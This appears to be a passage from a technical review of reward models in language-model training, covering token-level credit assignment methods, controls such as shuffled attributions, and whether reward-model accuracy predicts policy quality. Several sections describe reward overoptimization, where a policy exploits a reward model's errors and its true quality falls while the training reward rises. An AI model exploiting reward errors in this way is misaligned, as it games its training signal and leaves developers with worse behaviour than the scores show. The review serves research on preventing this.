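Training on preference pairs adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the layers below, while the autoencoder's encoder stays fixed. Changing one weight then has an exactly predictable effect on the score.

This design doesn't seem to make the reward model less accurate. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork 8B model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features contribute something. The evaluation lacks a comparison with an ordinary reward model that uses the same data and the same shortened network. The scores measure how well the architecture performs and are not evidence that anyone used an explanation to improve it.

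The paper comes closest to a repair in an experiment on safety. The researchers found the feature most strongly associated with the safer response in each pair, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the responses in RewardBench 2 again. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution for all other responses hardly moved. This shows that changing a feature's weight can control the score, but the paper doesn't report whether accuracy changed. The group of other responses also combines the bad answers to safety prompts with everything unrelated to safety. If the bad answers had risen as much as the good ones, the rise might not have been visible in the larger group, and the reward model would still prefer the same responses as before.

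The feature descriptions may also be unreliable. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased this weight to make the reward model more ethical might also reward polite sign-offs.

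## Can token-level attributions give reinforcement learning a better signal?

Token attributions can change how reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores without changing the scores themselves, as repairing the preference data or the reward model would. Researchers have tested this use of attributions on trained policies more often than they have tested any of the repairs.

### One score for many tokens

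A reward model usually scores only finished responses, so it is unclear which tokens were responsible for the score. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose the policy answers the train question with "About 1 hour 25 minutes" and the reward model gives it 1.0. The "25" makes the answer right, but the single final reward reinforces all five tokens equally (counting each word as one token). The effect of the "25" becomes clear over many samples, because answers containing "25" score higher than those containing "35" whatever the other words are. Until then, the policy also learns from coincidental links between tokens and reward, and long responses contain more of them.

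An attribution might speed this up. Suppose blanking out "25" lowers the score by 1.0, while blanking out "About" raises it by 0.2 because the reward model penalizes hedging. The table turns these effects into rewards, using the size of each effect as the token's share.

| | About | 1 | hour | 25 | minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when blanked out | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
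| Single final reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Even split | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Split by size of effect | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

### The null-token gradient

Wu and colleagues estimate the first row without blanking out each token in turn. Let $E$ be the list of vectors (embeddings) that represent the tokens inside the reward model, $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ that of the null token. For a small change in $e_i$, the reward changes by the gradient times the change. Treating the whole replacement as if it were small gives

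$$R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx R(E) + \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_\varnothing - e_i)$$

The attribution is the fall in reward, so

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

With two-dimensional embeddings, "25" might be at $(3, 1)$ and the null token at $(1, 0)$, a difference of $(2, 1)$. If the gradient is $(0.4, 0.2)$, the estimate is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.0$. But swapping one word for another is not a small change, and Wu and colleagues don't report how close the estimates come to the results of actually replacing the token.

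They convert the attributions within each step of reasoning into shares and add a bonus to the step's score, $R_s$:

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

If the train answer were one step with a score of 1.0, its tokens would get 1.05, 1.10, 1.05, 1.25 and 1.05. "About" lowered the score but gets the same bonus as "hour", because the formula ignores the sign of the attribution. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which penalises tokens that lower the score, but it produced a slightly worse policy. They suspect the cause was an imbalance between the positive and negative terms.

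### Results in mathematics

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. One arm used only an outcome reward for a correct final answer, while the other also added the token rewards to the advantage.

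Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the outcome reward alone gave 28.8% accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and adding the token rewards raised this to 40.3%. The advertised gain of 11.5% is in percentage points, and amounts to a relative gain of 40%, or about three and a half more problems solved per attempt at the set. The 4.9% gain on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, is also in points, since the outcome reward alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 2.0 points and the combination raised it by 6.9. The combination did better than the outcome reward alone on all 40 pairs of model setting and benchmark, and on one small model it reached the outcome reward's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the training steps.

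This comparison gives one arm a second reward model as well as an attribution. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separates the two:

| Reward | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.0% |
| Outcome + step scores | 50.6% |
| Outcome + step scores + signed token bonuses | 52.6% |
| Outcome + step scores + unsigned token bonuses | 53.8% |

The attribution therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points. In the second row, the reward is split almost evenly among tokens because every token in a step gets the same amount, so comparing against that row is a better control than the headline comparison.

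It is hard to see how such small bonuses had so large an effect. The shares in a step add up to 1, so in a step of 200 tokens the average bonus is 0.25% of the step's score. Even a token with a tenth of the step's influence gets only 5% extra. Halving or doubling $\eta$ changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The code may scale the shares differently from the published formula, or some of the 3.2 points may be variation between training runs, which the paper does not estimate.

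Some evidence suggests that the content of the attribution matters. Using the end-of-turn token instead of the padding token as the null token reduced accuracy to 50.3%, slightly below the arm with no bonuses. An all-zero embedding gave 51.4%, and the average embedding of the vocabulary gave 52.5%. But the published choice was the best in every such comparison, and Wu and colleagues made these comparisons on the same seven benchmarks they used for the headline result.

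In another of their experiments, a rival method called SPRO achieved about two-thirds of the null-token method's gain over GRPO alone, without using a reward model's attributions. SPRO derives token rewards from how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. When training started from a model already trained on mathematics and code, GRPO alone averaged 33.5% on six benchmarks, SPRO 38.4% and the null-token method 40.7%.

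### Attention and Shapley values

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation draws on the others. The method takes the last layer's weights at the position where the reward model produces its score, averages them over the attention heads, and gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its average weight. This adds almost no computation because the reward model has already computed the weights. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole score.

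Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, object that attention weights are not designed to assign credit. In one of their film reviews, attention gave much of the reward to the final full stop. They use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the pieces of text in set $S$ are present and blanks fill the other positions. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the $N$ pieces could arrive:

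$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose two pieces, "1 hour" and "25 minutes", score 0.2 and 0.4 alone and 1.0 together. "1 hour" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.4, and "25 minutes" gets the other 0.6. If the empty text's score is set to zero, the values always add up to the full score, and a piece that hurts the response can get a negative value. With $N$ pieces there are $2^N$ sets to score, so Cao and colleagues group tokens into phrases or sentences and use an approximation whose compute grows with $N^2$. The method also requires the reward model to give sensible scores to text with pieces missing.

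Both studies trained policies with PPO and included an even split. The first three rows below show Chan and colleagues' average rewards during training, and the last three show Cao and colleagues' rewards on test prompts after training.

| Task | Single final reward | Even split | Split by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 (attention) |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 (attention) |
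| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 (attention) |
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 (Shapley) |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 (Shapley) |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 (Shapley) |

In Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the even split achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 gain, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the policy at each token and very little from knowing which tokens the reward model attended to. They also found that when they forced the film reviews to be longer, training with a single final reward often failed, while every method that rewarded each token, including the even split, stayed stable.

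Cao and colleagues got the opposite result on dialogue, where the even split did worse than a single final reward, although they used Chan and colleagues' code and similar models. The two studies also disagree about film reviews, but there Cao and colleagues' result is the more favourable to the even split. One study measured rewards during training and the other after it, which may explain some of the disagreement. Given these conflicting results, researchers can't assume the size or even the direction of the even split's effect without running that arm. Cao and colleagues also report spreads of 0.00 or 0.01 over five seeds for their dialogue figures, which is surprisingly little for separate PPO runs.

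In another control on the film reviews, Chan and colleagues took attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. Policies trained this way got about as much reward as those rewarded only at the end, so the advantage depended on taking the weights from the reward model.

All the figures in the table come from the reward model used in training, so they show that the policy learned to score higher on that model. Only other language models judged answer quality. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the dialogue policy trained with attention attributions beat the one trained with a single final reward 69% of the time. The policies trained with Shapley attributions beat the same baseline 61% of the time on summaries and 56% on dialogue, and beat the attention-trained policies 60% and 55% of the time. Neither study had a judge compare its method with the even split, the comparison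 that would show whether the attribution improved the answers.

### Does redistribution change the goal?

Both papers claim that their method leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so that any gain comes from faster or more reliable learning. They rely on potential-based shaping, a result from Andrew Ng and colleagues. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, and add to each token's reward

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

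where $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the token. (There is no discounting of later rewards here.) Over a whole response the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value at the end minus the value at the start. If $\Phi$ is zero once the response is finished, the total added is $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$. That is the same for every response to the prompt, so the best response stays the best.

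*RED* fits this exactly. It subtracts the reward model's score just before a token from the score just after it, so $\Phi$ is the reward model's score for the unfinished text. Attention and Shapley values fit less well, because computing them requires the complete response. Chan and colleagues' proof uses a $\Phi$ that contains the final score. This $\Phi$ is a function of the text so far only if the policy's continuation is fixed, but in training the policy samples its continuation.

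A simpler argument applies to every split whose shares add up to the score. Each response keeps the same total, so the ranking of responses doesn't change. This holds for attention, Shapley values and an even split, and would hold even for random shares. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, a 2025 paper that builds token rewards from the attribution methods SHAP and LIME, makes a similar claim for all additive attributions. The guarantee is reassuring about safety, but it isn't evidence that an attribution is right.

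With PPO, an even split can encourage longer responses when scores are positive, even though the total reward does not. PPO credits each token with the rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that later tokens can't change the rewards of earlier ones. With an even split they can, because every token's share depends on the response's final score and length. For the five-token answer, the credits are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Stopping at the fifth token would be credited with 0.2, but continuing to ten tokens with the same final score would be credited with 0.6.

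Wu and colleagues' rewards have no such guarantee. Each token gets the step's full score plus a bonus, so the total reward for the five-token answer is 5.5 instead of 1.0, and a longer step with the same score gets a larger total. Their method's higher final accuracy may come partly from training toward a different goal.

### Shuffling the attributions

An even split only tests whether more frequent rewards are enough. To test whether uneven rewards help regardless of which tokens receive them, researchers can shuffle the attribution's values among the tokens of the same response. In the train example, "About" might then get the 0.5 that belonged to "25". If the policy learns just as well from the shuffled rewards, the explanation's placement of rewards didn't help.

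Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, ran this control. Their method starts from nearly the same formula as the null-token gradient, but compares the chosen token with the average of what the policy might have written there:

$$C_t(a) = \nabla_{e_t}R^{\top}\Big(e_a - \sum_b p_t(b)\, e_b\Big)$$

Here $p_t(b)$ is the policy's probability of writing token $b$ at position $t$. Comparing a token with the policy's own alternatives suits training better than comparing it with a null token, because an update moves probability between real alternatives. The token "25" would be compared mostly with other numbers of minutes. Hu and colleagues use these values to estimate how much reinforcing or suppressing each token would raise the reward, then use that estimate to weight the tokens' advantages. The weights are between 0.25 and 4 and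 average 1. Plain GRPO is then the even split, where every token has a weight of 1.

Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on general instructions with an ordinary reward model. The table shows how often judges preferred each policy's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Token weights | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All equal (GRPO) | 37.4% | 28.5% |
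| Null-token gradient | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| Score differences (*RED*) | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| The same weights, shuffled | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| Sizes of the gradients only | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Shuffling removed the whole gain and left the policy slightly worse than plain GRPO. This is the best evidence so far that a reward model's attributions can improve a policy through their content. But Hu and colleagues tried shuffling in only one of four settings, the one with the largest gain. In the other three, their method beat GRPO on AlpacaEval by 0.9 to 5.5 points. They report variation over three runs for their own method but not for the others.

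The null-token gradient did no better than GRPO here. Wu and colleagues built the method for mathematics, with a score for each step, but Hu and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own method, on open-ended instructions with one score per response. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains in mathematics, but it suggests they may not carry over to ordinary reward models. *RED* did far worse than GRPO even though its rewards fit the shaping theorem. The theorem is about the best possible policy, not how quickly training approaches it, and it doesn't apply if a learner uses each token's reward without adding the later ones.

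The last row shows that bad attributions can ruin a policy. These attributions kept the sizes of the two gradients in Hu and colleagues' formula but ignored whether they point the same way. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), which takes token rewards from the gradients of a judge model, versions that used only the size of the gradient still clearly beat plain GRPO, though by less than the full method did. The measures of size, policies and tasks all differ, so it is unclear why using only size failed in one case and helped in the other.

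A second shuffling experiment had a similar result, although its rewards came from automatic checks instead of a reward model. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write database queries. For each check, they weighted the tokens in a response by how much the model's predictions of them changed when it was also given the information the check uses, such as an error message. Accuracy was 73.15% with these weights, 71.55% with equal weights and 71.03% with shuffled ones.

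Random weights are a weaker control than shuffled attributions, which preserve both the concentration of the weights and the average advantage. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes an arm that draws each token's weight uniformly at random between 0 and 1. These weights are rarely as concentrated as a real attribution, and they halve the average advantage, so either change could explain a difference between the arms.

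### When random rewards work

Controls matter even more because some models improve when the reward carries no information, as Shao and colleagues reported in the "Spurious Rewards" experiments (2025). *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME.

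Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which they say strengthens the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but not Llama. It also found that the official chat format sharply lowers the Qwen model's accuracy before reinforcement learning. It argues that the measured starting accuracy is probably too low, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning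 to recalling stored answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination, at least for its own training data, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by a coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the strings. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it.

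Wu and colleagues' 11.5-point gain also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both arms of their experiment used correct outcome rewards, so random rewards can't directly explain the difference, but small bonuses might still have strengthened habits the model already had. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the token rewards also added 5.9 points for the same model on the 2025 AIME, where the gains from random rewards had mostly vanished, and raised a Llama model's average accuracy by 9.4 points. Running the null-token method with shuffled attributions on both model families would test this explanation directly.

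## Does a better reward model produce a better language model?

Most studies that clean preference data or repair a reward model measure the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark. They assume that a policy trained with the more accurate model will also be better. The evidence mostly supports this for best-of-n sampling, but not for reinforcement learning. Among reasonably good reward models, accuracy poorly predicts which one will train the best policy.

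### Three ways the link can break

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses from other language models, but during training the reward model has to judge the policy's own responses. Suppose the policy in the train example always answers either "1 hour 25 minutes" or "1 hour 35 minutes". A reward model that can reject "3 hours" but not "1 hour 35 minutes" won't improve this policy, even if it scores well on a benchmark full of answers like "3 hours".

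Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how large this difference can be in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The reward model trained on none of the policy's responses had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback pairs (76.2%) and the lowest on pairs from the policy (58.7%). The one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63.0% on UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% on pairs from the policy.

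Optimization also favors responses that the reward model still overrates. Best-of-n does this only mildly, because the reward model can only pick from the n samples. Best-of-16 can therefore make a response at most 16 times as common. If the policy writes a high-scoring wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes the answer more common and so gives the next update more copies to reinforce.

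In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score on the reward model used in training kept rising, but its score on the large reward model rose and then fell.

Later work has examined which reward model errors harm training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, errors on sufficiently rare responses hardly affect training. But the threshold for "sufficiently rare" in their bound shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as training continues.

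*R-Align* (2026) describes a recent case of overoptimization. It compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of returning only a number. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the other policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. The reward models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the collapse. Still, a developer who looked only at benchmark accuracy and the reward curve would have missed it.

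The third problem is that a reward model can rank every pair correctly but score good responses so little above bad ones that the policy learns little. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions about journey times, and on each one it gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Reward model A scores the right answer 0.02 higher on all 100 questions, so its accuracy is 100%. Reward model B scores the right answer 1.0 higher on 80 questions and 1.0 lower on the other 20, so its accuracy is 80%.

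Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer to a question and $\Delta$ its lead in score. If the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer and the learning rate is 1, then each step of policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, changes the log-odds of the right answer by

$$2p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With reward model B, the first step moves the log-odds by 0.5, which raises $p$ from 50% to 62% on the 80 questions and lowers it to 38% on the other 20. With A, the first step moves the log-odds by only 0.01. The table gives the average share of right answers over all 100 questions.

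| Training steps | Reward model A (100% accurate) | Reward model B (80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 52% | 76% |
| 500 | 94% | 80% |

Reward model A eventually produces the better policy, but most developers would have stopped training long before then. If training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, more training doesn't fix this. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, A's policy could never get past 60%, because beyond that point the penalty outweighs the tiny gain in reward.

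Multiplying A's scores by 50 would fix this example. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation within each group of responses. But with a real reward model, this division also enlarges small, arbitrary differences between equally good answers.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in score between two responses drawn from the policy:

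$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The variance is 0.0001 for A and 0.25 for B. The time needed for any fixed improvement provably grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance as the variance shrinks.

They also tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using a public reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human judgments as the "true" reward. They compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. The policy trained on the compressed scores improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward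 models and sometimes fell.

Correcting an error in a reward model can slow training. Suppose the policy often answers "about an hour and a half" and almost never "1 hour 25 minutes", and the correct rewards are 0.8 for the vague answer and 1.0 for the exact one. With these rewards, the policy may first learn to give the vague answer almost every time. Progress then stalls because almost every sample gets the same reward. A reward model that wrongly gives the vague answer −1 avoids this stall.

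Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long in their simplified setting, and they found a similar effect in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts with two formatting constraints. When the model was initially much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When it was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint, both reward schemes tended to work.

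### Accuracy and best-of-n

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so small gaps between their scores don't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in coding and mathematics.

The largest test is in *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had preference training. They had 113 reward models pick the best response and scored the picks on seven tests covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction-following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of its picks was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality section was the best predictor, and its mathematics section was especially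 predictive of results in mathematics and coding.

The researchers deliberately chose a weak policy because stronger ones got more of their 16 responses right, leaving fewer wrong ones for the reward models to avoid. The correlation might therefore well be lower for a policy that a developer would release.

A correlation across 113 very different reward models is also of little use for predicting the effect of a small repair to one model. Malik and colleagues trained four reward models that scored between 59.1 and 60.0 on the benchmark, and the models' best-of-16 results ranged from 51.2 to 53.6. Benchmark gains as small as those from RewardExplainer's targeted data are therefore a poor guide to best-of-n performance, but testing best-of-n directly takes little compute because the policy needs no training.

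### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before PPO. They trained some of the reward models on reversed preference labels to see how a very poor reward model would affect the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
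| Same model family as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but very poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model (Llama Instruct) | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family, prompts from another dataset | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.72. Without the three very poor reward models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a very poor reward model, but among the others, higher scores tended to go with worse policies. The reward model with the best best-of-16 result produced a policy that scored 54.5, barely better than no training.

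The negative correlation comes largely from the three Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same family as the policy. They found the same pattern when they replaced their benchmark with RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and other benchmarks.

Even without this mismatch, a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy. The nine reward models in the first row all matched the policy. Their benchmark scores differed by 19 points, but their policies differed by 1.2, and the most accurate reward model didn't train the best policy. A before-and-after comparison could therefore have the same problem, even though a repaired reward model has the same base and mostly the same data as the original.

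Two features of the experiment may hide real differences. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training configurations, so their results would not show whether a policy peaked early and then got worse. The nine tasks also measure general skills, and a repair that made a policy less sycophantic might not change its scores on them.

Other studies also found weak or negative correlations. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality among the top reward models of the time. In the Pythia experiments, Razin and colleagues compared six reward models after one epoch. The increase in true reward had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs, and 0.83 with reward variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation,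 at 0.94. The researchers acknowledge that the negative correlations are due in large part to the artificial reward model, which had perfect accuracy but scores squeezed close together.

Shang and colleagues used 13 public reward models instead. They trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each reward model, and again measured the result with ArmoRM. To remove some of the mismatch between benchmark and training, they computed accuracy on the prompts used for training. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training generally makes such responses less common. This version usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations were still below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They report similar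 trends with RewardBench 2 accuracy, and with another reward model or a GPT model as the judge.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Probing Preference Representations* (2026). Wang, Huo and colleagues (not the Wang, Hu and colleagues who tested sparse autoencoders) froze ten reward models and trained small classifiers on each model's final activations to predict six qualities of a response, such as whether it is harmful or correct. A classifier's accuracy measures how well the reward model represents a given quality. They then used each reward model to train a Llama 3.1 8B policy by PPO. For every quality, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8.

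But the ten reward models all used the same recipe, with two sizes of base model and five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data probably improved both the classifiers and the policies, so the result may not hold for reward models that differ in other ways.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Predictor | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 |
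| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | RewardBench 2 score | 0.72 |
| The same, without the three very poor ones | 14 | PPO | RewardBench 2 score | −0.72 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO | Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Accuracy on training prompts | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
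| Wang, Huo and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Accuracy of classifiers on activations | Above 0.8 |

The high correlations for reinforcement learning with a benchmark score or a classifier come from sets of reward models that include very poor ones or that differ mainly in how much data they were trained on. A typical repair makes a decent reward model slightly more accurate, and accuracy is least reliable at predicting the trained language model's quality in such cases.

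A benchmark closer to the policy's eventual task may better predict the policy's quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims to correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. But the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the relationship between reward model accuracy and policy quality poorly understood.

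### How far the studies of explanations went

Researchers can test an explanation of a reward model by detecting the model's faults, measuring its accuracy, evaluating the responses it selects in best-of-n sampling, or evaluating a policy trained with it. Most of the studies in the table that changed preference data or repaired a reward model went no further than measuring accuracy.

| Study | Action based on the explanation | Furthest test |
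|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Swap suspicious labels | Reward-model accuracy, after a test of detection |
| Shi and colleagues (SAFER) | Drop suspicious pairs | Reward-model accuracy |
| He and colleagues (RewardExplainer) | Fine-tune on pairs that contradict a bias | Reward-model accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues (SteerRM) | Remove formatting features | Reward-model accuracy |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Unlearn pairs behind bad answers | Trained policy, with GPT-4 as a judge |
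| Wu and colleagues | Reward individual tokens | Trained policy, with checkable answers |
| Wang, Huo and colleagues | Skip doubtful samples during training | Trained policy, with GPT-4 as a judge |

The last row shows a second experiment from *Probing Preference Representations*. For each of the six qualities, Wang, Huo and colleagues group the reward model's activations into clusters. During PPO, they leave a new response out of the update if its activation is far from every cluster, which they take as a sign that the score depends on something unknown. This is a loose kind of explanation, because being close to a cluster doesn't prove that the score depends on that quality. For comparison, they discard the same number of responses at random.

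| | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 57.4% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Random responses skipped | 54.3% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| Distant responses skipped | 62.5% | 9.9% | 27.6% |

Skipping distant responses had a win rate 8.2 percentage points higher than skipping random ones, but its loss rate was also 3.0 points higher. If a tie counts as half a win, the lead falls to 2.6 points. Each method had only one training run, so the advantage may not be real. Still, the experiment tests an explanation on a trained policy and includes a control, which few of the other experiments do.

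### Measuring the trained policy

Journey times have known answers, so they are easy to mark independently. Open-ended tasks need a judge other than the repaired reward model. A second reward model is a poor choice if it has the same base model or training data as the repaired one, because it may have the same faults.

Malik and colleagues found some evidence that models from the same family share preferences. They used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models from each family ranked that family's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did. A judge from another family is therefore safer, and two judges from different families are better still. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used ArmoRM as their main judge, so they were right to repeat experiments with a different one.

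Judges may also favour longer answers, so a comparison should account for length. A logistic regression can predict the judge's choice from the difference in length, and the fitted model then gives the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose the new policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If its answers are 50 words longer on average, and each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, then length accounts for 0.25. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54% at equal length.

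Adjusting for length can go too far when the repair was meant to change length. If people prefer the new policy's answers because they are shorter, the adjustment removes part of the benefit. Researchers should report results with and without the adjustment, along with the average length of each policy's answers.

A sample of human ratings can show whether the judge is biased towards one policy. The raters should compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still be biased. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 comparisons. If the judge picked the new policy's answer in 10 of those and the old policy's in the other 10, the errors cancel out. If it picked the new policy's answer in 14, it gave that policy eight more wins than people did.

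The policies also need to be compared at the same distance from the starting model. Researchers usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages over the trained policy's responses how much more probable each has become:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the starting one. If training subtracts $\lambda$ times this distance from the reward, the best possible policy is

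$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. A repair that spreads the scores out will move the policy further in the same number of steps. The policy may then look better because it has learned more, or worse because it has started to exploit the reward model's errors, even if the repair did not make the reward model more accurate.

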